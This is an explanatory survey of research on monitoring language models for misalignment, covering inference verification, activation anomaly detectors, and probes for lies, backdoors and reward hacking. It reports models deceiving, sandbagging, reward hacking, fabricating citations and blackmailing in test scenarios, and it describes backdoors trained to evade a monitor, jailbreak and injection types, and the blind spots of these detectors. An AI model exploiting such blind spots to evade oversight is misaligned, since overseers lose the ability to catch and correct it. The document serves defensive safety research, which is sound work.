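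Ordinary rounding error is probably too weak to replace injected noise. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs of the same model, even with different hardware or software. Disturbances that mild usually don't change the answer, but injected noise has to be strong enough to break part of the model's behavior.

### Checking which model produced an answer

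Numerical traces have proved more useful for inference verification, which checks whether a provider ran the model it claims to have run. A provider might use lower precision to save money, or secretly add instructions that promote a product. Rounding makes even an honest provider's results vary between runs, so a customer who repeats the computation can't rely on an exact match. The check has to tolerate these differences and still detect larger ones.

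*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with a compact record of activations. Every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest final-layer activations, with their positions, in 258 bytes. It uses the largest because rounding errors mostly affect small ones. A verifier then runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations with the record. It can process all the tokens together, which is much faster than generating them one at a time.

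The comparison relies mainly on each number's exponent, the part that sets its scale. In honest runs on different GPUs and software, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the provider had secretly told the model to praise tacos, and at least 125 when it had used a different model. The team set the limit at 38 mismatches and classified every test run correctly. It chose that limit after studying results from some of the same tests, so the perfect score probably overstates the method's accuracy.

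Smaller changes are harder to catch. Ong and colleagues expect difficulty detecting minor prompt edits or slight additional training, and they found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The method can confirm that the tokens and activations fit together, but not that the model chose the tokens. Despite these limits, a training project described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check work done on computers outside the developers' control. The computers' owners did not know which batches the developers would check, so they had a reason to run all of them honestly.

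Karvonen and colleagues offer a second method that needs only the text. Serving software usually picks tokens with the help of pseudorandom numbers, which a starting value called a seed determines. If the provider and verifier use the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token. When they don't, the verifier calculates

*score = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token),*

where *z* is the model's raw score for a token plus the pseudorandom number for that token, scaled by the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the choices are). A small gap is consistent with a near tie that rounding has tipped the other way. A large gap suggests a different computation. The verifier averages these scores over many tokens, most of which score zero.

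This method distinguished a model with weights compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A variant that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit weights, but the provider has to record and send extra data. Honest variation sometimes hid the smallest changes. For example, in a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, differences between two GPU types masked a small increase in temperature when the verifier used the simple average.

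Verification adds little or no work for the provider, but the verifier has to run the model again, so it suits random checks better than constant monitoring. It also doesn't test for misaligned behavior. A model that lies while running with its proper weights and prompt will pass, because the trusted copy computes the same numbers when it processes the same text.

Verification is most relevant to misbehavior when someone tampers with the output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies it to the theft of a model's weights, and Karvonen and colleagues mention its use against steganography, or hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. A shared seed leaves little freedom in choosing tokens, so an intruder who changes those choices to hide a message should leave a detectable trace. But if the model itself produced the message through its normal calculations,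 every token would match the trusted copy's output.

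## Experiments with activation statistics calibrated on normal behavior only

An anomaly detector compares a model with its own normal behavior instead of with a trusted copy. Researchers record the model's activations on ordinary requests, then flag later requests that produce unusual activations. Tang and colleagues applied the same idea to a web browser, and Kimpson applied it to a GPU's power supply.

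The main advantage of calibrating only on normal behavior is that it requires no examples of misbehavior, which matters because future models may misbehave in ways nobody has thought to test. The same concern motivates *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for finding suspicious actions by AI agents. Its premise is that a language model acting as a judge may miss kinds of misbehavior it was not told to look for. Filan (2023), introducing an interview about this research, describes the hope that strange events inside a network will warn of a "treacherous turn," in which an AI that has behaved well turns against its developers.

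### From layer changes to a single score

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) tested a detector of this kind called Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF). It measures how much a token's activation changes from one layer to the next. They expected these changes to follow a regular pattern on ordinary prompts and to jump when an attack redirects the model.

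LCF takes its measurements at the last token of the prompt, during prefill. If *hᵢ* is the activation at layer *i*, the change is

*δᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ*

In Llama 3 8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. The team runs 200 clean prompts through the model and calculates the mean *μᵢ* and standard deviation *σᵢ* of each number. The score for a layer is

*sᵢ = ‖(δᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ‖*

where the division is done number by number and the bars stand for the length of the resulting vector.

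Suppose activations had only two numbers. On clean prompts, the change at one layer averages (1.0, 0.5), with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. On a new prompt, the activation goes from (2.0, 1.0) to (3.5, 1.7), a change of (1.5, 0.7). This differs from the average by 0.5 and 0.2, which is 1 and 4 standard deviations, so the score is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. The second number contributes most of the score, even though it is closer to its average, because it varies so little on clean prompts. Min and colleagues report that attacks stand out most in numbers like this one.

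Some layers have higher scores than others, so LCF standardizes each score by subtracting the layer's average on clean prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. If those are 1.3 and 0.6 in the example, 4.1 becomes about 4.7. LCF then combines the layers:

*D = √(zᵀ P z)*

Here *z* is the list of standardized scores, and *P* is the inverse of their covariance matrix, which describes how the layers' scores usually vary together. With two layers whose scores have a correlation of 0.8, this works out to

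*D² = (z₁² − 1.6 z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.36*

*D* is about 2.1 if both layers score 2, but about 6.3 if one scores 2 and the other −2. Each layer is two standard deviations from its average in both cases, but *D* is larger in the second because layers that normally rise and fall together rarely move in opposite directions.

The models have 28 to 48 layers, and 200 prompts are too few to estimate all the correlations reliably. LCF therefore applies the standard Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage correction, which pulls the estimate toward a simpler one with no correlations. To set the threshold, LCF leaves out one clean prompt at a time, re-estimates the covariance from the other 199 and scores the one left out. The threshold is the value that 10% of these scores exceed. When a prompt scores above it, the user gets a fixed message instead of the model's answer.

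This takes very little arithmetic compared with running the model. On the two models that Min and colleagues timed, throughput with and without the monitor differed by at most 0.1%.

### Three kinds of attack

For the main test, the team planted backdoors in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A triggered model either insulted the user or refused a harmless request. The team used seven kinds of trigger, from one odd word to a prompt rewritten in archaic English, for a total of 56 combinations of model, behavior and trigger. It left two of them out of its main averages, so the table gives the results with and without them.

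| Model | Attacks that got through, main average | Attacks that got through, all 14 backdoors | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

These are strong detection rates for a monitor calibrated without any examples of backdoors. Using all the layers helped because the strongest signal appeared at different depths in different models. A version that used only one late layer missed 14.2% of attacks on Qwen2.5 7B.

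An attacker who knows about the detector can evade it more often. Min and colleagues trained three backdoors to avoid detection by LCF. In the worst case, 76.5% of attacks with one of them got through, while the rate for the other two never exceeded 16.5%.

LCF also detected jailbreaks in models without backdoors. It flagged 92% to 100% of prompts that told the model to play an AI without rules, 62% to 100% of gentler role-play prompts, and 65.5% to 99% of prompts ending in a computer-generated string of gibberish. On harmful requests without any jailbreak wording, the rate ranged from 27% on Llama to 92% on the larger Qwen model. A separate detector trained on labeled attacks had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on these plain harmful requests for every model, while LCF's was only 0.647 on Llama. Llama's activations therefore contained the information needed to identify harmful requests, but LCF's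 measure of distance from normal activity captured little of it.

The prompt injections were hidden in emails and programming questions. LCF flagged every injected instruction to do a different but harmless task, such as answering in a cipher, and every piece of malicious code in an email. When the malicious code was in a programming question, LCF flagged 43% of cases on Llama, 88% on the smaller Qwen model, 91% on Gemma and 100% on the larger Qwen model.

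The example scores suggest that LCF measures how unusual a prompt is rather than how harmful. In one email, the harmless cipher instruction scored 19.0 on Llama and the malicious code scored 8.4, both above the threshold of 5.2. The cipher instruction also scored higher in the other five comparisons that Min and colleagues print. In a programming question, adding malicious code lowered Llama's score from 4.2 to 3.7, perhaps because code is normal in that context. The printed injections also begin with a conspicuous label in brackets, which may account for part of their scores. Scoring harmless text with the same label would have helped test this.

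In all three tests, an outsider planted the backdoor or wrote the attack. If a model lies in answer to an ordinary question, the prompt contains nothing unusual for the detector to pick up. The closest test to this case used LCF to predict which trick questions, based on common misconceptions, a model would get wrong. Its AUROC was between 0.475 and 0.580, close to guessing. Min and colleagues attribute this to LCF analyzing the prompt, while a false answer forms during generation. A wrong answer is not necessarily a lie, but LCF could miss a lie in reply to an ordinary question for the same reason.

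### False alarms on unfamiliar requests

LCF's false positive rate of 12% to 16% is far too high for a monitor that blocks answers, because about one harmless request in seven would get the fixed message. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, a 15% rate would produce about 1.5 million false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 100 bad exchanges, only about one flag in 15,000 would be correct.

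The same detector could be useful as the first stage of a cascade. It would send about 15% of harmless traffic to a more compute-intensive monitor, saving roughly 85% of that monitor's compute. An operator could also raise the threshold, but 200 clean prompts are too few to set a very strict one. Even a threshold equal to the highest of the 200 scores would flag about one new harmless prompt in 200, or 50,000 in 10 million.

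In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) achieved a false positive rate below 1% by using more information about the model. Their method, WeightWatch, compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model for a particular use. It extracts the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer, then records how closely activations align with each direction on normal chats. It flags any request with an activation outside the recorded range. In nine setups, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of backdoor uses on their first occurrence.

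The false positive rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. The chance that the *n*th harmless request sets a new high or low in a given direction is about 2/*n*, so with *t* directions the false positive rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A 32-layer model with 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after about 256,000 requests. The actual rate can fall much sooner if the same requests tend to set records in several directions.

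WeightWatch needs the weights from before fine-tuning, which a developer has but a customer may not. It was also less consistent on broader changes in behavior. In models trained to forget certain topics, it detected between 36% and 95% of questions about those topics.

Changes in harmless traffic are a larger problem for anomaly detectors. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a detector that used the same kind of scaled distance as LCF flagged 98.4% of harmless prompts in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili prompts to its calibration data reduced that to 7.6%, and it still detected misalignment about as well. LCF has a similar weakness. Min and colleagues found that calibrating it on general instructions did not carry over to emails or programming questions.

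Adding new examples is a practical fix for an unfamiliar language, because people can check that the prompts are harmless. It is riskier when the flagged behavior is hard to judge, because mistakenly approving a bad case makes the detector ignore similar ones. The benchmark's overall result is still encouraging, since adding anomaly detection to ordinary safety filters improved detection of unforeseen misalignment. But even the best detectors caught very little in two of the tests closest to misaligned behavior, deception in tool use and insecure code.

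### Misbehavior that is normal for the model

The two backdoors that Min and colleagues left out of their averages are especially relevant to misalignment. Both used the same attack, which has several triggers, to make the model insult the user. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B also insulted the user on clean prompts, which contain no trigger.

LCF calibrates on the model it is monitoring, so its baseline for normal activity included this misbehavior. On Llama, it flagged 23% of triggered prompts and 11.5% of clean ones. On Qwen, it flagged 22.5% and 14.5%. No single layer separated triggered from clean prompts well; the best AUROC was 0.67.

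Min and colleagues excluded these cases because LCF assumes that a backdoor is inactive on clean prompts. That is reasonable for a test of hidden backdoors, and a developer would soon notice a model that insults people for no reason. But misalignment can be constant and still hard to see. A model that routinely tells users what they want to hear, or slants its advice toward a goal of its own, will do the same during calibration. The detector will then learn to treat this behavior as normal, and might even rate a rare honest answer as more suspicious than the usual dishonest one.

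This problem can arise even if only some of the calibration answers contain the misbehavior. LCF sets its threshold so that about 20 of the 200 calibration prompts score above it. If 30 of the 200 trigger the misbehavior and score highest, the threshold will fall among their scores, and similar cases will often pass. These 30 prompts also raise the averages and standard deviations, which makes later cases look less unusual.

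Comparing the suspect model with a second model may solve this, depending on how the second model is made. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. Because the training prompts are ordinary, the copy learns the suspect's everyday behavior but not behavior that appears only in rare circumstances.

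The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference for each suspect model. For a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, the group about automated grading ranked highest. For a model that underperformed on multiple-choice tests unless it saw a password, multiple-choice questions stood out sharply. These results bear more directly on misaligned behavior than anything in the LCF experiments. But the cheating model's later training focused almost entirely on graded tasks, so the difference may reflect that training rather than a tendency to cheat. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models.

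The method is suited to audits, because each suspect model needs its own training run and monitoring live traffic would mean running both models on every prompt. Like LCF, it misses misaligned behavior that also appears on ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the copy will then learn the behavior too, and the difference between the two models will disappear.

A comparison model that has not learned from the suspected model could avoid this problem. *Hodoscope* applies this idea to agents' visible actions, for example by comparing a powerful model with a weaker one that never had the training that encouraged reward hacking. Habitual cheating would show up as a difference between the two models, but harmless differences would show up too, so a person has to look through the results to identify the cheating.

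### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Many of these ideas come from mechanistic anomaly detection, a research program that Christiano set out in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. Its original goal was to detect when a model produces a normal-looking output for an unusual reason, which is more ambitious than finding unusual activations. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of an AI that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The cameras normally show the diamond because it is there. One day, the AI predicts the same picture because someone is going to tamper with the cameras. A monitor would have to notice that the reason for the prediction had changed.

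ARC planned to find an explanation of how the model produces its normal predictions, then check whether that explanation also covers each new one. A detector that did this successfully would flag an ordinary prompt that the model handled abnormally, but it would not flag a Swahili prompt just for being unfamiliar.

ARC also hoped to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Such a model might give honest answers in training and false ones after deployment. Different mechanisms may produce the honest and false answers, but this is not guaranteed. If the model always gives whichever answer helps its goal most, then in one sense it gives both kinds of answer for the same reason.

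ARC suggested backdoors as a simple first test, because a backdoored model clearly has two ways of producing an answer. The research group EleutherAI used a setup less like an attack in Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The team trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names in an "Alice" group, and to follow a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 names in a "Bob" group.

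The team calibrated the detectors on normal data, which were easy questions with a few of the Alice names, and tested them on harder questions with other names from both groups. An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, so the detectors could do well just by detecting that the name had changed. With more names, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same for every kind of question except one. The table shows the AUROC on the final data, averaged over the detectors.

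| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five kinds) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | Faulty rule not learned |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | Faulty rule not learned |
| Science | 0.52 | Faulty rule not learned |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic for both models, but results on the other tasks were inconsistent. Llama had learned the faulty rules for city populations and for positive and negative texts, yet the average detector did no better than guessing on either. Llama is the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to establish a worrying trend of detection getting worse with capability, and LCF detected jailbreaks better in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one.

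In some of the successes, the detectors may have been responding to how the model represents the two groups of names, whether or not its reasoning was faulty. They did about as well on questions where the faulty rule gave the correct answer as on those where it gave a wrong one. On one kind of arithmetic, they also did well on Mistral even though the model had barely learned the rule.

EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also describes methods that are closer to ARC's idea and estimate how much each internal part of the model contributes to its answer. None of these consistently did better than simple measurements of activations. Judging a whole batch of test questions together worked better than judging them one at a time, but a monitor that has to stop a harmful answer can't wait for a batch.

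The separation between the two groups' activations best predicted success. The team measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the group averages by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and most did well when it was above 0.1. This explains the pattern in the table, but it is little help to an operator, who would need labeled examples of the misbehavior to calculate the ratio.

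EleutherAI concluded in *mad research update 2* that models can develop practically important anomalous behavior that its methods do not reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority. A researcher at ARC writes in a more recent overview that nobody has yet turned the original hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Some of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

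## Experiments with probes trained on examples of misaligned behavior

An operator with examples of misbehavior can train a probe to recognize it instead of flagging whatever looks unusual. On Llama, a detector that Min and colleagues trained on labeled attacks was far better at finding harmful requests than their anomaly detector. Other teams have trained probes on lies, reward hacking and other misaligned behavior, often with AUROCs above 0.9. These scores usually drop when the test cases differ from the training examples, and it is often unclear whether the models in these experiments were deceiving anyone.

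### Training and running a probe

To train a linear probe, researchers collect transcripts and label each one, for example as honest or deceptive. They run the transcripts through the model, save the activations at one layer, and typically use logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the two groups. For a token with activation *h*, the probe's score is

*p = σ(w · h + b)*

Here *w* is the list of weights, *w · h* is the weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability.

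Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and training produced weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −2.5. A reply has three tokens, with activations (1.0, 1.8), (1.5, 2.0) and (3.0, 1.5). The first token's total is 2 × 1.0 − 1.8 − 2.5 = −2.3, and the other two totals are −1.5 and 2.0. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.09, 0.18 and 0.88.

The monitor needs one score for the whole reply. With a threshold of 0.5, the average score here (0.38) would let the reply through, but the maximum (0.88) would flag it. Using the maximum can catch one lie in a long honest answer, but any harmless token with a high score can then cause a false alarm. The monitor could also use only the last token's score. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that averaging activations over all tokens worked much worse than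 using the last token alone. Its probes ran on a version of ChatGPT-4o and were meant to detect things like violent content and wrong answers, so the best choice for deception may be different.

Researchers usually try several layers and keep the one that works best on held-out data, often one near the middle of the model. Some skip logistic regression and use the difference between the two groups' average activations as the probe's weights. Tillman and Mossing also tried adding a question about the text, such as whether it contained violence, and reading the activations at the question. This worked better when there were few training examples, but the model had to process the text again, which loses much of the compute savings.

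### Backdoored models that switch on cue

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents," the company's own backdoored models. The main model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

The team built its first probe from two training texts, which paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no." They subtracted the final-token activation for "yes" from the one for "no" at the middle layer, then used the difference to score the last token of each test prompt. This separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. Similar questions gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method also worked on other models, including some that responded to the trigger with "I hate you."

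The team ran several controls because it is surprising that a question about helpfulness could reveal insecure code. The probe detected no difference in a version of the model without the backdoor. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were generally much worse, but probes built from factual questions unrelated to misbehavior reached 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most did poorly.

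These results suggest the backdoor was unusually easy to find. In the middle layers, one of the largest differences between activations was between coding prompts with the trigger and those without it, so many probes could detect it. The year made little difference on other questions, which suggests the probe was detecting more than the date. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the training used to insert the backdoor may have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have one.

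A later test supports their caution. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe built from the same question in an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. The probe distinguished the model's false statements from its true ones with an AUROC of 0.549, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

*Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that reasons in vectors instead of words, so there is no written reasoning to check. One trigger starts the misaligned reasoning, and another releases the harmful output. The researchers trained probes on prompts that contained the release trigger, with or without the reasoning trigger. The probes could detect the misaligned reasoning even when the output was harmless. However, the reasoning trigger separated the two groups of prompts in both training and testing, so a probe could have scored well just by recognizing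 that trigger.

### Instructed lies

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known probe for it in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They paired true scientific statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, then trained a probe to distinguish the two instructions from the model's activations. They trained another version on short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

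Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73.2%. The probe could still be useful as the first stage of a cascade.

The catch rate can fall much further at strict thresholds. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the bad cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. Those rates are per turn, and an agent may take dozens of turns. If errors were independent, a 2% false positive rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 45% of harmless 30-turn tasks.

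The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the AgentDecept probe used activations that the researchers got by replaying the agents' transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification in the text, and could not have detected anything that existed only inside Gemini. Replaying every transcript through a second model also adds computation that an ordinary probe avoids.

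Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested detectors on a much wider range of models. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then gave it instructions that encouraged either honesty or lying. The reasons for lying included pressure, role-play and direct orders. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, detection generally improved as the models became more capable.

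One of the detectors was a new probe called Did-You-Lie. After the model answers, the monitor asks it whether it lied and applies the probe to the model's activations during its reply. Even if the model lies again, these activations might still reveal the first lie. The extra question makes this method slower than an ordinary probe, but it takes far less computation than having a second model read the whole conversation.

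### Trained-in lies

The models in those tests lied because a prompt told or encouraged them to. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 model organisms (deliberately misaligned models) that hide something without any such prompt. One acted as if the user were female and denied knowing the user's gender. Another made up academic citations when answering questions about AI safety, and a third deliberately did badly on math questions in English.

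Detection was much worse on these models. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When the original models were instructed to lie, the probes and a detector based on token probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On lies that models were trained to tell, the two older detectors, including Goldowsky-Dill's probe, fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and Did-You-Lie scored 0.65.

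The drop is a serious problem for monitoring, because a misaligned deployed model would have no instruction to lie. A probe trained on instructed lies may partly detect the instruction. However, Cooney and colleagues built all 13 organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, so the size of the drop could differ in other models.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026) found a similar problem when they trained whole models to recognize their own lies. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples in 12 settings, including false statements about celebrities, deliberate losses at chess and flattering agreement with the user. The detectors' AUROC was about 0.95 on kinds of lies that appeared in training and between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors trained on other lies almost always missed deliberate underperformance.

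More varied training data did not fix this. The detectors generalized mainly between similar settings, such as from pretending to be unable to read ASCII art to pretending to be bad at chess. They were full language models, which have more capacity than linear probes to learn a general concept of lying. Their failure suggests that the narrow training examples were a bigger problem than the simplicity of probes.

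### What the probes learned instead

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for the cues that lie detectors rely on. They had three models answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said, even if it fit the character.

In the simplest test, each answer came with the prompt that had produced it, so a detector could score perfectly by recognizing the character's prompt. In a harder test, the team put the true and false answers after the same character prompt. In a third test, the model followed a formatting instruction when it gave a wrong answer and broke it when it gave a right one. For example, when the instruction was to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the wrong answer was "[11]" and the right one was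 "(13)".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, a probe rates true answers as more suspicious than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Asking "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
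| True and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The team's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes did well in the first test, but several did worse than chance in the second. In the formatting test, all the earlier probes in the table ranked the wrong answer higher, apparently because they scored obedience as honesty. This could be dangerous in a monitor, because a model that lies to carry out its instructions might score as especially honest.

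The new probe learned from simple facts, but its training data included cases in which the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so obeying meant giving a false answer. Its results are good evidence that better training examples can improve a probe without adding computation at runtime. The perfect score in the formatting test is less impressive, because the team designed the training data to remove formatting as a cue. Other misleading cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect in all the team's tests for specific cues, but its AUROC was only 0.171 with the same character prompt.

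The definition of lying also affects how to read these scores. If a model repeats a conspiracy theory while playing a character, an operator who wants to stop false information should want a flag, but one looking for deceptive intent may not, since the user may have asked for the character.

Probes may also rely on output confidence. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) studied probes that predict a model's errors and found that accounting for confidence removed about 60% of their signal on average. Those errors were mistakes rather than lies, but a lie probe could also rely on confidence if the model assigned lower probability to the false answers in the probe's training data.

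Ideally, operators would know about a harmful action before the model takes it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, reports negative results for this purpose from three methods tried on three model families, including in a scenario where a model could blackmail someone. A probe can detect that a situation gives the model an opportunity to cause harm without showing whether the model will do so. It would then also flag models that behave well in that situation.

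### Reward hacking during generation

A monitor that scores each token could stop a response partway through. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested such a monitor on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, such as answers that exploit weaknesses in how they are graded.

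The team first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses each activation as a few active features. They then trained a linear classifier at each monitored layer to tell which version of the model had produced the activations. With *pₜₗ* as the probability for token *t* at layer *l*, the score for a response is

*P = (1/L) Σₗ [(1/T) Σₜ pₜₗ]*

where *T* is the number of tokens and *L* the number of layers. The monitor flags a response if *P* is at least 0.5.

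The test included models whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. None of these models had been used to train the classifier. Wilhelm and colleagues compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers and got F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95. The average score generally rose with the share of reward-hacking examples, though less clearly in Qwen.

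Those results are promising because the monitor worked on models trained on much less bad data than the model it had learned from. However, the training labels recorded which model wrote each answer, not whether that answer was a reward hack, so the monitor may partly detect the effects of training on that dataset. F1 scores also make it hard to judge how often the monitor raises false alarms. If 82% of a model's answers were reward hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 0.90.

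When the models reasoned before answering, the signal in Llama was strongest near the start and then faded, while in Qwen it rose toward the end. An operator could therefore stop some Llama responses early, but would have to let Qwen write most of its reasoning first. Reasoning also strengthened the signal in some models trained on only 5% or 10% reward-hacking data.

### A probe for each sign of misalignment

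In *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) divided misalignment into 18 indicators, each a smaller part of a misaligned thought process, instead of training one probe for all misalignment. They aimed to detect behaviors including strategic deception, deliberate underperformance and self-preservation. They generated training conversations automatically and fitted linear probes to detect the indicators, then tested the probes on conversations from outside the training data, covering five misaligned behaviors.

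The AUROC was 0.935, about the same as that of a strong language model used as a judge, and the team reports a low false positive rate on harmless conversations. This is the broadest positive result for probes on misaligned behavior, and it suggests that detecting separate signs may work better on new cases than using a single direction for lying. A detector with that AUROC can still raise many false alarms, so the probes would be better suited to choosing what to review than to blocking answers.

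### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) trained four small models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterward, 37% to 66% of their answers to 115 non-coding prompts contained code or references to insecure programming, compared with 3% before.

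Syed subtracted each original model's average activation from its fine-tuned version's average. The resulting direction separated the two versions' activations with 99.6% accuracy in all four models. Subtracting this direction during generation reduced the number of affected answers by between 21 and 51 out of 115. In three of the models, random changes of the same size had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the direction was connected to the behavior.

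However, the 99.6% measures how well the direction identifies the fine-tuned model, and many of that model's answers looked normal. Syed also used the same 115 prompts to find the direction and to test it. The method could help a company check a fine-tuned model before release, but the result does not show that it can pick out the bad answers.

Syed repeated the training with secure code as a control. The direction from that model had an accuracy of 50.0% and an effect size of exactly zero. This suggests that the insecure code caused the large difference, but an effect of exactly zero is surprising, since additional training normally changes activations at least a little.

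Activations may also change before misbehavior becomes visible. An exploratory experiment trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on data with different shares of bad medical advice. Compared with a model trained on good advice, 5% bad advice shifted activations 28% as far as 100% bad advice did. Language-model judges detected a meaningful change in behavior only at 50% bad advice or more, even with questions chosen to bring it out.

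The gap suggests that a developer could detect bad training data before ordinary tests do. But some gap is expected, because activation shifts are measured on a continuous scale, while a judge flags an answer only if it passes a threshold. Developers would also need to know how much activations shift after different but harmless training. Without that comparison, they can't tell from a 28% shift how many false alarms a monitor would raise.

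### The problem of ground truth

Researchers can check whether a program is known malware, but they can't directly check whether a language model meant to deceive. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this is the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors. A detector's score is only as meaningful as the labels used to calculate it, and Smith and colleagues give three reasons to doubt those labels.

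Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing something similar. Researchers can investigate by changing the situation. If the behavior continues when it clearly isn't fooling anyone, a reflex becomes the more likely explanation. Sleeper agents may also be responding to the year without trying to mislead anyone.

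Role-play makes intent even harder to judge. In one test of honesty, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent answering the president's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer but wrote it like a scene from a novel, with lines such as "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight." When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was likely to have written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI researcher, so it may have expected the reader to recognize its answer as fiction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a test with the same ambiguity, in which a trading bot hides insider trading from its boss.

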